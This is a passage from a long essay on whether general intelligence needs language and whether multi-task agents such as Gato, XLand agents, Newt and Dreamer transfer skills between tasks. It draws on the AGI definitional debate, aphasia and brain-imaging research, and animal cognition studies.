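The Turing machine argument is also too broad. An old laptop with unlimited memory could run any program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent, because being able to run the right program is different from being able to discover it through experience. The argument from limited resources rules out every finite system, so it doesn't show anything particular about humans, and a standard that nothing could meet isn't much use for comparing a person with a chess program.

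Hassabis's other argument is better. He finds it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. If humans could adapt only to the tasks evolution prepared them for, it is hard to see how they designed aircraft. A defender of LeCun could say that engineers reuse evolved abilities such as planning and spatial reasoning, but abilities useful so far outside their original purpose are roughly what most people mean by general. However, the 747 took many people and many generations to produce, so it shows less about what a single brain can do.

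Hassabis has also changed his standard. Goldfeder and colleagues quote an earlier definition in which he said AGI should be able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". On their axes, that definition concerns doing human tasks, while his reply to LeCun concerns learning anything computable. A person could meet the first standard and fall far short of the second.

### Comparing agents by what they can learn

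Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An AI has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills.

On this view, it is pointless to ask whether the XLand agent is generally intelligent. We can only ask what an agent can learn and how long it takes. AdA adapts much faster than Dreamer's algorithm, which can learn a much wider range of tasks, and the proposal gives no way to weigh speed against range.

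An agent that has not yet learned a language might still have SAI, but one that could never learn a language would not, because human tasks include writing novels and negotiating contracts.

Goldfeder and colleagues call their definition most similar to Chollet's, but unlike his formula, their measure doesn't correct for what a system already knows. LeCun himself seems to want such a correction, since he says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* that intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, not accumulated knowledge or skills.

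ARC-AGI-3 is a test of this kind. A system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without any instructions in words, and the organisers compare the number of actions it takes with the number people take. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the language model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. How quickly a system adapts can therefore depend a great deal on whether the tester lets it keep its earlier reasoning.

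Goldfeder and colleagues expect SAI to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, and from world models. They name Dreamer 4, a later version of Dreamer, as an example. They are less hopeful about models that produce text one piece at a time, because errors add up. LeCun argues that if each step has a probability $e$ of going wrong, the chance that $n$ steps are all right is $(1-e)^n$, which is less than 1% for a 1% error rate and 500 steps. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, and a model that tests its own program and fixes the bugs does correct errors. Language models also learn from text by self-supervised learning, so the case for that method doesn't count against language.

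### Whether "anything important" brings generality back

The term SAI leaves out the word "general", but its definition covers at least as many tasks as the definitions it is meant to replace. The paper's abstract describes an AI that can learn to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do". The formal definition covers "any task humans can do", important or not, and adds useful tasks beyond human ability. Hendrycks and colleagues require only the mental abilities of a well-educated adult.

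Requiring an AI to be able to learn anything, instead of do anything, doesn't help either, because the No Free Lunch theorem is about learners and applies equally to both. SAI avoids the theorem only because it excludes useless tasks. If excluding tasks is allowed, a definition limited to human tasks avoids the theorem too.

Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined which tasks are useful. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards and say that the choice hardly affects their argument. But the choice could largely determine how an agent without language rates. Many useful tasks involve reading and talking if usefulness depends on what people get paid for, but language may matter very little if it depends on what humans can't do at all, such as controlling a machine that needs a thousand adjustments a second. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same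 difficulty, because its results depend on the choice of reference machine.

The proposal removes human ability as the upper limit. It also doesn't require one network to do everything. A single learning algorithm could produce a separate specialist for each task, as Dreamer's does on a small scale, and any generality would then belong to the algorithm.

It is unclear how much the two sides really disagree. In the LessWrong discussion of *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, one commenter notes that LeCun expects machines to surpass humans eventually "in all domains where humans are intelligent", which most people would call AGI. Another thinks the reasonable part of his position is a complaint about terminology. Hassabis doesn't think today's language models are enough for AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, but said it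 might take one or two more breakthroughs.

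## Whether thought can be general without language

The fifth view is that humans have general intelligence because they have language. Rothschild's *Language and Thought* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who speculated in 1996 that a mind with language may be so different from one without it that we shouldn't call them both minds.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, point out that some people think all thought requires language, while others think only certain kinds do. Language might be necessary for those kinds, or it might only make them faster and more accurate. It might also be necessary while a child's mind is developing but not afterwards. Only necessity would rule out a general agent without language. If language merely helps, such an agent could perhaps compensate with more experience or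 better built-in knowledge.

### Davidson on belief

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, defended one of the strongest versions in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). He held that a creature without language can't have *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it will rain or hoping that it won't. He didn't deny that animals have other mental abilities. His main argument has two premises:

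- To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of a belief.
- To have the concept of a belief, a creature must have language.

Davidson supports the first premise with the example of someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. Davidson thinks this person can be surprised only if he notices that his belief was false, so he must already know that beliefs can be false. For the second premise, Davidson argues that we learn the difference between how things are and how they seem to us by communicating with others about the same things. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, traces this idea to an analogy with surveying. A surveyor can work out how far away something is by sighting it from both ends of a baseline, but not from one end alone.

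Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that both premises are true only if "the concept of a belief" changes its meaning between them. If it means understanding that someone can be mistaken, the first premise looks false, because most three-year-olds fail the standard tests of this but clearly have beliefs. If it only means treating things as real whether or not one can see them, the second premise looks false, because a dog that looks behind the sofa for its ball seems to do this without language.

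Davidson's own method for finding out what people believe is to look for the interpretation that makes the best sense of everything they do. Roskies notes that Davidson would apply this method to a silent person, so he needs a separate reason for not applying it to animals, whose behaviour often makes sense too. For example, many animals make nearly optimal choices about where to feed, although instinct may explain some of this.

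*Animal Belief* (2000) accepts Davidson's conclusion but finds his argument inadequate. It argues instead that a believer must be able to tell a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, that this requires thinking about how things might have been, and that such thinking requires language. But much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a creature without language can think about how things might have been.

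Even if Davidson was right that beliefs require language, an agent might not need them to be generally intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure counts only what an agent achieves, so an agent that succeeded in every environment would get the top score whether or not it had beliefs.

### Language as the link between mental systems

The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke make a more limited argument. They start from the idea that animals and infants have separate mental systems for different subjects, such as space, objects and small numbers. (Spelke is a main author of the Core Knowledge theory, from which Chollet took his list of what people know at birth.) Each system works well by itself but can't use information from the others. However, people have words for all these subjects, and grammar lets them combine those words, as in "the toy is to the left of the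 blue wall". Carruthers and Spelke conclude that language is what lets us combine information from different systems.

This argument is a more serious challenge than Davidson's to the idea that agents without language can think generally, because combining different kinds of knowledge is a large part of what people mean by general thought. If Carruthers and Spelke are right, an agent without language might be good at both navigating and counting but unable to count the doors it has passed.

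Carruthers also thought we do this combining in sentences of inner speech. In *Talking to ourselves*, a commentary on his work, Slezak (2003) points out that this is a separate claim. Experiments can test whether language carries information between mental systems, and the answer could be yes even if we don't think in words.

### The object in the corner

The best-known test of the combination claim began with Ken Cheng's 1986 finding that rats looking for food in a rectangular box often went to the corner diagonally opposite the right one. Both corners have a long wall on the same side, so a rat that relies only on the shape of the box can't tell them apart. The rats could have used other cues, such as the brightness of a wall, to find the right corner, but they seemed to ignore these cues. Linda Hermer and Spelke later saw the same behaviour in young children searching for a toy in a small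 rectangular room with one blue wall.

Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) tested adults in a similar room. Each person watched an experimenter hide an object in a corner, turned around with their eyes covered until they lost their bearings, and then looked for the object. Adults normally chose the correct corner, which means they combined the shape of the room with the colour of the wall. But when they had to repeat recorded speech during the task, they went to the opposite corner about as often as to the correct one. Clapping along to a rhythm did not have this effect. The researchers concluded that adults need language to combine the two kinds of information.

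Later experiments count against this conclusion. In 2001 and 2002, Amy Learmonth and colleagues reported that young children use a coloured wall if the room is larger, including toddlers too young to describe the hiding place. If children fail in a small room because they lack language, the size of the room shouldn't matter. When Ratliff and Newcombe repeated the adult experiment in 2008, people who had clear instructions beforehand could use the coloured wall even while repeating speech, and a spatial task interfered at least as much as a verbal one.

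Fish are an even clearer counterexample. In 2002 Sovrano, Bisazza and Vallortigara trained redtail splitfins to find the way out of a rectangular tank with one blue wall. The fish learned to pick the correct corner and avoid the opposite one. Rhesus monkeys also succeeded in a similar task when the coloured cue was large enough.

Language may still help. Jennie Pyers and colleagues (2010) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua, where a new sign language had developed within a few decades. People who learned the language after it had developed more consistent ways to describe left and right were better at finding a hidden object after being disoriented.

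A defender of Carruthers and Spelke could reply that the fish combined only two kinds of information and needed training, while language lets people combine any kinds immediately. This may be true, but the original experiment doesn't support it, because it also involved only two kinds. Fedorenko and colleagues add that people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still find their way around.

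### Relations between relations

In "Darwin's Mistake" (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue that human and animal minds differ in kind. They accept that animals notice relations such as one object being larger than another. But they think only humans can reason about relations between relations, regardless of what the things involved look like. For example, a person can see that a password is to an account as a key is to a door, although passwords and keys look nothing alike.

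In a common test of relational reasoning, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and has to choose between BB and CD. The right answer is BB, because the shapes in that pair are also the same. Fedorenko and colleagues note that some non-human primates have passed tests of this kind after learning symbols for concepts such as "same", which suggests that something like a word can help. But in 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows passed the test with pairs of shapes without learning such symbols.

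Penn and colleagues had already argued that an animal could pass these tests by noticing that the shapes vary in CD but not in AA or BB, without understanding the relation. This is a fair objection to tests with pairs of shapes, but it also means we need harder tests before we can say what animals can't do.

In "Darwin's Mistake", Penn and colleagues argue that the gap between humans and animals is deeper than language or culture alone could explain, though people sometimes cite the paper as evidence that general thought depends on language. In their view, an animal with words would still be unable to reason about relations as people do. Their theory therefore allows for an agent that has this ability without language, even though no animal has it.

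### Learning a language as the test

*A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Park, 2020) proposes testing for human-level intelligence by seeing whether an agent can acquire language. It distinguishes three levels of intelligence. Earthworms rely on behaviour fixed by evolution, rats also learn from their own experience, and humans also learn from the experience of others.

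Park thinks this last ability is the essential function of language. Suppose you have never seen cola. You could try some, like it and become more willing to drink it, or someone could tell you that it's a dark, fizzy drink that tastes good. Park defines human-level AI as an agent that, for every possible experience, changes its behaviour equally whether it has the experience or is told about it. A dolphin wouldn't meet this standard by heeding a warning that there's a shark behind the reef, because it already knows to avoid sharks. It would meet it if it learned to avoid baited hooks because another dolphin had described being hurt by one.

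The test is much easier to meet than the definition. An agent that starts without language passes if it learns *part* of a language in a suitable environment, without explicit rewards. Park argues that an agent that can learn one description this way can go on to learn all the others. This doesn't follow, because an agent might learn words for objects but never learn to use "unless" or "yesterday". Roskies mentions evidence that certain birds and mammals have some linguistic abilities, but no dog has gone on to learn the rest of English.

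The proposal still has an advantage over tests that require fluent conversation, because it doesn't penalise an agent for not having language yet. Park compares a child who grows up alone in a jungle, and lacks only the right environment, with an animal that grows up in a human home and still doesn't learn to talk. An agent without language could resemble either of them, and we can't determine which from its silence alone.

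Rothschild bases a different argument on AI, whose development he calls an enormous experiment in cognitive science. He says one result is that only systems with extensive training on language can reason across many subjects. His explanation is that a description keeps the facts people care about and leaves out most of the rest, so a system has far fewer possibilities to consider when it predicts what comes next. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3.

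This is a plausible reason why language makes general reasoning easier to learn. It's weaker evidence that language is necessary, because Rothschild limits his claim to AI systems "for now" and leaves open how much language shapes human abilities. Text also differs from video in content as well as form, since it contains conclusions people have already reached, and a system trained on it benefits from them.

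### People who lose language

A stroke can destroy much of a person's language, and researchers can then test which kinds of thinking remain. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with severe aphasia after extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men still understood many single words but had largely lost grammar. They could not reliably match the sentences "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" to the correct pictures.

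Arithmetic also has a kind of grammar, because 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in different roles. The researchers tested whether the men could still use this structure.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences with reversible roles (guessing gives 50) | 49 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Subtractions in both orders | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Divisions in both orders | 37 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
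| Problems with brackets | 45 of 64 | 52 of 64 | 43 of 64 |

In a problem such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2), someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. The men made between one and four mistakes of this kind in 64 problems, so most of their errors had other causes. They could also apply a rule repeatedly to produce new results, an ability that people often consider special to language. When Varley and colleagues asked for a number between two whole numbers, and then for increasingly large ones still below the upper number, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and so on.

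The men were probably not translating the problems into words. S.O. chose the correct written word for a quantity only 14% of the time but always wrote the correct digit. Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish the symbol "9" from the word "nine", because mathematical notation doesn't engage the brain's language areas. This distinction supports treating XLand's goal grids as something other than human language.

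Arithmetic is only one ability, and S.O. had been a university professor with advanced knowledge of mathematics. But according to Fedorenko and colleagues, others with severe aphasia can plan, reason about causes, solve logical and scientific problems, and understand what other people believe.

Some people with aphasia do less well. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier work with Raven's matrices, in which people with aphasia had more trouble when they had to work out a relation among the shapes than when they could simply continue a visual pattern. Baldo and colleagues think this selective difficulty links reasoning to language and isn't just a sign of general mental decline. The review *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?*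 adds that stroke patients with poorer comprehension and naming also tended to do worse at sorting cards by an unstated rule.

Fedorenko and colleagues argue that such results arise because the brain areas for language lie close to others that support reasoning, so a stroke can easily damage both. If so, many people with aphasia will reason badly even though reasoning doesn't depend on language. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes 17 people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding language. One group had almost normal abilities on non-verbal tests, another had problems mainly with attention and recognition, and a third had severe impairments in all the areas tested.

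One person who can solve a problem without language is enough to show that language isn't necessary for solving it. Failures are weaker evidence that language is necessary, because the people who fail may have lost other abilities as well. The correlations still bear on the weaker claim that language helps, and Baldo's results suggest that it may help most with the relations that Penn and colleagues consider distinctively human.

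### Two networks in the brain

Brain scans support the same conclusion as the aphasia cases. Reading or listening to sentences activates a set of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that Fedorenko and colleagues call the language network. A different set, the multiple-demand network, becomes active during many kinds of difficult task. The two networks lie side by side in the frontal lobes, so when damage there lowers someone's intelligence, it's hard to know which network's damage is responsible.

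Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tried to separate them by studying 80 people with brain damage. They first mapped each network in healthy volunteers. For the multiple-demand network, 63 people memorised four or eight positions in a grid, and the researchers looked for areas that were more active with eight. For the language network, 220 people read sentences and lists of invented words. The researchers then estimated how much of each network a patient had lost:

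$$D = v\sum_i l_i\,p_i$$

Here $i$ runs over tiny cubes of brain tissue, each with volume $v$. The value of $l_i$ is 1 if the cube is damaged and 0 if it isn't, and $p_i$ is the share of volunteers in whom that cube belonged to the network. So 10 cubic centimetres of damage in an area that belonged to the network in 30% of volunteers counts as 3 cubic centimetres.

Woolgar and colleagues compared these amounts with each patient's loss of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They measured fluid intelligence with puzzles made of shapes or letters and estimated earlier ability from age and a reading test. They also asked patients to name as many words as possible beginning with F, A or S. In the table, a negative correlation means patients with more damage did worse.

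| Damaged network | Correlation with fluid intelligence | Correlation with naming words |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Language | 0.04 | −0.28 |

Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of problem-solving ability, while damage to the language network did not. In the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Do we need language to think?* (2018), Woolgar says the findings weaken the case that language is central to advanced human reasoning.

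The effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the differences between patients. The researchers also excluded people with obvious aphasia, so the study can't show how someone who has lost nearly all language would do. Varley's study did examine severe language loss, but in only three people, so the two studies are more convincing together than separately.

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is mainly for communication, and that it reflects the sophistication of human thought without producing it. They report that the brain's language network is largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about other people's beliefs. They also point out that many people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability, have close to normal language.

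*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) complicates the claim that the language network is inactive. Healthy people judged whether events in drawings were plausible, and their language areas responded even though the drawings contained no words. But two people with global aphasia did almost as well, so activity in the language network doesn't prove that a task requires it. The initials and test scores of these two people suggest that they were S.A. and P.R. from Varley's study. If so, the aphasia evidence comes from fewer people than the number of publications suggests.

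### Whether language had already done its work

The most important objection is that all these patients learned language long before they lost it. The British Psychological Society made this point soon after Varley's study appeared, noting that the three men were not brain-damaged from birth. Varley and colleagues accept that number words may help children acquire mathematical concepts, and that grammar may help them learn other systems with a similar structure. Woolgar and colleagues also limit their conclusion to mature brains. Patients who can still reason after losing language might not have developed that ability without it.

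In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) make this objection as part of a general reply to Fedorenko and colleagues. They argue that language processing becomes specialised as we gain experience with it, so the brain areas that process language can be separate from other areas in adults even if language shaped what those other areas do. In their view, a vocabulary is a collection of ideas that earlier generations worked out. For example, almost any child can learn a system of number words, though hardly anyone could invent one.

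They also cite experiments on people whose language is intact. People learn categories more easily when the categories have names, and they have more trouble learning rules when they have to use language for another task at the same time. These results show that language still affects thinking in adulthood. But they show only that language helps, not that it is necessary, since people can still learn categories without names.

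*Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (Watumull, 2024) goes further and argues that language creates thoughts, which we mainly use to communicate with ourselves. But the argument relies on aesthetics and linguistic theory, neither of which explains how someone who can't put a sentence together can still solve problems that contain brackets.

The best evidence about development comes from deaf children whose parents can hear and don't know a sign language. Some go years with little or no exposure to language. Fedorenko and colleagues say these children can still learn mathematics, understand chains of causes and reason about relations, although some abilities develop late. Lupyan and colleagues emphasise that, without a conventional sign language, the children struggle with some spatial problems and with understanding what other people believe. They add that deaf adults without number words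 have trouble representing exact numbers, even in a society that uses numbers all the time.

The two sides mostly agree about the facts but disagree about whether lacking language damages children's ability to think or only deprives them of information. The distinction matters for theories of the mind but less for an artificial agent trained without language, which lacks both a language to think in and everything people could have told it.

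These children are an imperfect model of an agent without language, because they live among people who have language, see how others use tools and numbers, and often invent gestures to communicate with their families. They also have human brains, which may have evolved to support language. Still, if a child can learn to reason about causes with so little language, it's hard to argue that all complex thought requires it.

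Patients with aphasia provide the clearest evidence that reasoning can continue without language, but they had language before. An agent that never had language is closer to an animal or a deaf child without sign language, whose abilities are real but more limited.

### A general factor in animals

Animals have no human language, so studying them is one way to study general intelligence without it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) surveys animal abilities, including how dogs solve spatial puzzles and how New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to catch insects. Impressive skills alone don't show generality. A pigeon can fly home from more than 100 kilometres away, but this may be a specialised ability that pigeons evolved. Psychologists therefore look for signs that the same underlying ability affects performance on many different tasks.

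In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, now called $g$, influences how people do on mental tests of every kind. People who do well at one test tend to do well at others. To find such a factor, researchers give many individuals the same tests, calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, and look for a weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If all pairs among $n$ tests have the same positive correlation $r$, the share it captures is

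$$\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}$$

If each pair of five tests has a correlation of 0.5, the general factor explains $(1 + 4 \times 0.5)/5 = 60\%$ of the variation. But even if the tests are unrelated, the share is 20%, because any one test accounts for a fifth of the variation. So a general factor that explains a third of the variation is less impressive than it sounds.

Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way, telling stimuli apart and learning to avoid something unpleasant. The tasks made different demands on the mice's senses, movements and motivation. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and one factor explained 38% of the variation, as it would if every pair of tasks had a correlation of about 0.22. Mice that explored more also learned better, so the factor may partly reflect curiosity or boldness.

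The results for primates are mixed. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) tested 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks and found no single general factor in either group. The chimpanzees had one factor for spatial tasks and another for the rest, while the children had separate factors for spatial, physical and social tasks. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 99 chimpanzees a similar set of tests and found a general factor. Genetic differences accounted for about half of its variation.

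Researchers can also compare species instead of individuals. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) collected reports of tool use, social learning, deception, innovation and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. Species with more reports of one behaviour usually had more of the others, even after the researchers corrected for several possible sources of bias. This suggests that these abilities evolved together, but it doesn't show that a single process produces them in an individual animal.

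Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed this research in 2017 and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They also warned that finding a statistical factor isn't the same as finding general intelligence, and called for tests of whether the factor predicts abilities such as flexible problem solving. Poirier and colleagues (2020) were more sceptical. They combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive tests and found an average of only 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. In a set of five tests, however, that average would produce a factor that explains about 35% of the variation, close to the 38% Matzel found in mice.

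A general factor also describes why some individuals do better than others, but it doesn't measure how many things any of them can do. If every member of a species could learn anything equally well, there would be no differences to analyse and no general factor. In a species that could do only five simple things, a disease that made some animals worse at all five would produce a strong general factor. Hernández-Orallo's generality metric avoids this problem because it is based on which tasks a single individual solves.

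What animals can do is therefore better evidence than how their scores correlate. In the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) argue that many animals are intelligent if intelligence means learning and adapting well enough to survive in a complex, changing environment. They see the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees as continuous with that of humans. This supports the claim that *some* general intelligence is possible without language. But nobody has found a non-human animal that does science, so animals don't show how far such intelligence could go.

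### From possible minds to existing agents

Some kinds of general thought are very likely possible without language, given what people with severe aphasia, deaf children without sign language, and animals can do. But language may still be necessary to develop the full range of human abilities. No human has ever developed that range in isolation from people who use language, and a case that settled the question would be hard to find. Even a deaf child who learns arithmetic without sign language relies on notation and methods that people with language developed.

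None of this shows that any existing agent is generally intelligent. Some people can reason without language, but that doesn't mean every agent without language can. The men in Varley's study could reason because of what remained in their brains, including decades of experience with objects, people and numbers. Woolgar's results suggest that they relied partly on the multiple-demand network, and nobody has shown that the XLand agent or NitroGen has anything that serves the same function.

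Evidence that animals can generalise without language also doesn't show that an artificial agent can. The fish learned to combine the shape of a tank with the colour of a wall, but researchers still have to test whether a network that plays a thousand games combines what it learned in one with what it learned in another.

Lupyan and colleagues expect AI systems trained without language to be capable of the kinds of intelligence found in other animals, but to struggle with understanding other minds, reasoning by analogy and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival. The most direct test, they say, would compare networks trained on language with others trained only on non-linguistic data, using versions of the tasks that don't require words. Artificial agents make this comparison possible, since researchers can't deliberately raise a child without language.

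## Whether multi-task agents transfer skills or only store many

A network that plays a thousand games may have learned things that help in all of them, such as how objects fall and how enemies behave, or it may have stored a separate routine for each game and some way of picking the right one. Its scores on those games could be the same in both cases. The difference should show up in a new game, where shared knowledge would help and most stored routines would not.

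### Measuring transfer

A simple measure of transfer is the experience an agent needs to reach some score on a new task from scratch, divided by the experience it needs after training on other tasks:

$$T = \frac{N_{\text{from scratch}}}{N_{\text{after earlier training}}}$$

Suppose an untrained agent needs 800,000 steps to learn to open a drawer reliably, while an agent that has practised other tasks needs 200,000. Then $T = 800{,}000 / 200{,}000 = 4$. If $T$ were 1, the earlier training would have made no difference. If the practised agent needed a million steps, $T$ would be 0.8, and the earlier training would have slowed the learning.

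This ratio leaves out the earlier training. If that training took 60 million steps and saves 600,000 on each new task, the agent has to learn 100 new tasks before the savings equal the steps already spent. $T$ also depends on the chosen score, and it is undefined if the untrained agent never reaches that score. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the amount of practice and comparing scores.

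In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) trained an agent called Newt on 200 simulated tasks. They then chose 20 tasks that Newt had never practised and trained a separate copy of it on each. For comparison, they trained new networks from scratch on the same 20 tasks. The table gives the average normalised scores.

| Agent | Before practice | After 100,000 steps |
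|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.013 | 0.480 |
| Newt | 0.192 | 0.868 |

Newt's lead grew from 0.179 to 0.388, which suggests that Newt learned the new task faster as well as starting ahead. A stored routine that happened to fit the task could explain the head start. That head start may also have caused some of the faster learning, because an agent that sometimes succeeds gets more reward to learn from.

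### How training on one task can harm another

*Negative transfer* means that training on one task makes an agent worse at another. To see how this can happen, imagine a network with a single adjustable weight $w$. Task A works best when $w = 1$ and task B when $w = -1$, and the error on each task is the squared distance from its best value. Training on both tasks minimises

$$(w-1)^2 + (w+1)^2 = 2w^2 + 2$$

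which is smallest at $w = 0$. There the error is 1 on each task, although two separate networks would have had no error at all. Learning stops at this point because the correction from task A exactly cancels the correction from task B.

Real networks have millions of weights and can use different ones for different tasks, but only if their inputs distinguish the tasks. Some of Newt's tasks involve the same robot and the same objects, so its observations don't show which object to move. Hansen and colleagues therefore gave it a sentence describing its body and its task. Newt averaged 0.438 on the 200 training tasks with these sentences and 0.371 without them. But numbering the tasks worked as well as describing them, so on the training tasks the language seems to have served mainly to identify the task.

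*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* names conflicting corrections from different tasks as one of the main obstacles to training a single agent on many tasks. Separating the tasks inside the network avoids the conflict, but complete separation prevents anything learned on one task from helping with another. A good multi-task agent therefore has to share what its tasks have in common and separate the rest.

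### Copying hundreds of experts

Reed and colleagues showed in 2022 that one network, Gato, could hold a very wide range of skills. They converted all their data into sequences of small units called tokens. They split text into fragments of words and images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They represented a button press as a whole number, and a continuous quantity, such as the angle of a robot's joint, as one of 1,024 possible values. Atari play and conversation then had the same format, and Gato learned to predict the next action or word in either. To make Gato act, a program feeds it the latest observation and turns the action tokens it predicts into button presses or joint movements.

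Gato scored more than halfway from random play to expert performance on over 450 of its 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games, but a network of the same design that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44. Negative transfer may explain the gap, or Atari may just have been a small part of what Gato had to learn.

To test transfer, Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned (further trained) a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared networks previously trained on the full training set, only on tasks from the same simulator, only on text and images, or not at all.

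In two of the tasks, swinging a pole upright on a cart and assembling parts with a simulated robot arm, the network trained on everything did best. It beat even the network trained only on tasks from the same simulator, so training on other data apparently helped. Training on text and images alone did not help with the pole and made the arm worse at assembly. In a 3D maze where the agent had to collect apples in the right order, practice in other mazes was enough for a nearly perfect score. Training on text and images also helped in the maze, possibly because the mazes look a little like photographs. In Atari boxing, the untrained network did better than any of the others. Reed and colleagues suspect this is because the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

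*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on agents that act in physical or simulated worlds, concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network among its tasks. That seems fair, since Gato is good evidence that one network can hold very different skills but much weaker evidence that learning one skill helps with another.

### Learning to deal with unfamiliar tasks

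Gato copied experts on a fixed list of tasks. In XLand, software kept generating new tasks, which made memorising solutions much less useful. But an agent learns little from a task that is trivial or hopeless, and randomly generated tasks are often one or the other. Stooke and colleagues therefore had the agent and a player that acts at random try each proposed task ten times. The agent trained on the task only if it passed three tests:

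- The agent rarely got a high score.
- The agent usually did clearly better than the random player.
- The random player did badly.

As the agent improved, harder tasks replaced easy ones. Stooke and colleagues also trained agents in five generations, with each generation first learning from the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for achieving a goal and then for undoing it, which encouraged them to explore. New agents trained with the task filter and this form of exploration earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, while agents trained without them learned nothing useful.

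The final test consisted of 1,678 combinations of a landscape and a game, each with seven different co-players, or 11,746 tasks in all. The fifth-generation agent earned some reward in 95% of them. Because some games offer far more reward than others, Stooke and colleagues compared its scores with the best their trained agents could achieve in each game. Its median score was 112% of this reference, and its score at the tenth percentile was 82%. They also designed 42 tasks by hand, some unlike anything the generator normally produced. On these the agent met its goal for an average of 585 out of 900 steps, which is at least 65% of the best possible result.

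The agent's network has a memory that carries information from one step to the next. In an unfamiliar task, the agent often tries things until it reaches a state that satisfies its goal. Its weights don't change while it does this.

For tasks that remained too hard, Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned the agent for 100 million steps. Its scores often rose dramatically, while networks that started from scratch often failed completely. This is strong evidence of transfer, although $T$ can't express it, since an agent that never succeeds has no learning time to divide. The fine-tuning took only about 30 minutes of computing. But 900 steps are two minutes of play, so 100 million steps come to

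$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{900} \times 2 \text{ minutes} \approx 154 \text{ days}$$

of play without a break, which would be an extraordinary amount of practice for a person.

AdA reduced this to a handful of attempts. Its designers added hidden rules to XLand, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch, so the agent had to experiment to find out how each task worked. During training it got several trials at the same task and could remember the earlier ones, so information it gathered in one trial could help it in the next. As with the first XLand agent, training concentrated on tasks of suitable difficulty.

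*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not seen. Both improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, especially over the first few trials. One version of the comparison divides each side's scores by that side's own maximum to correct for systematic differences between people and the agent. The resulting curves show how quickly players approach their best performance, but not how good it is.

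### An algorithm that starts again every time

Dreamer's results aren't evidence of transfer, although people often mention it alongside these agents because it has mastered so many tasks. The work on Dreamer's third version, DreamerV3, appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

Dreamer compresses what it observes into an internal state and learns to predict how this state will change. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), part of the state carries memory forward and part is random, which allows for events that Dreamer can't predict with certainty. Dreamer's other networks use the state to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the game will continue. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that Dreamer practises on predicted sequences that each start from a situation it really experienced.

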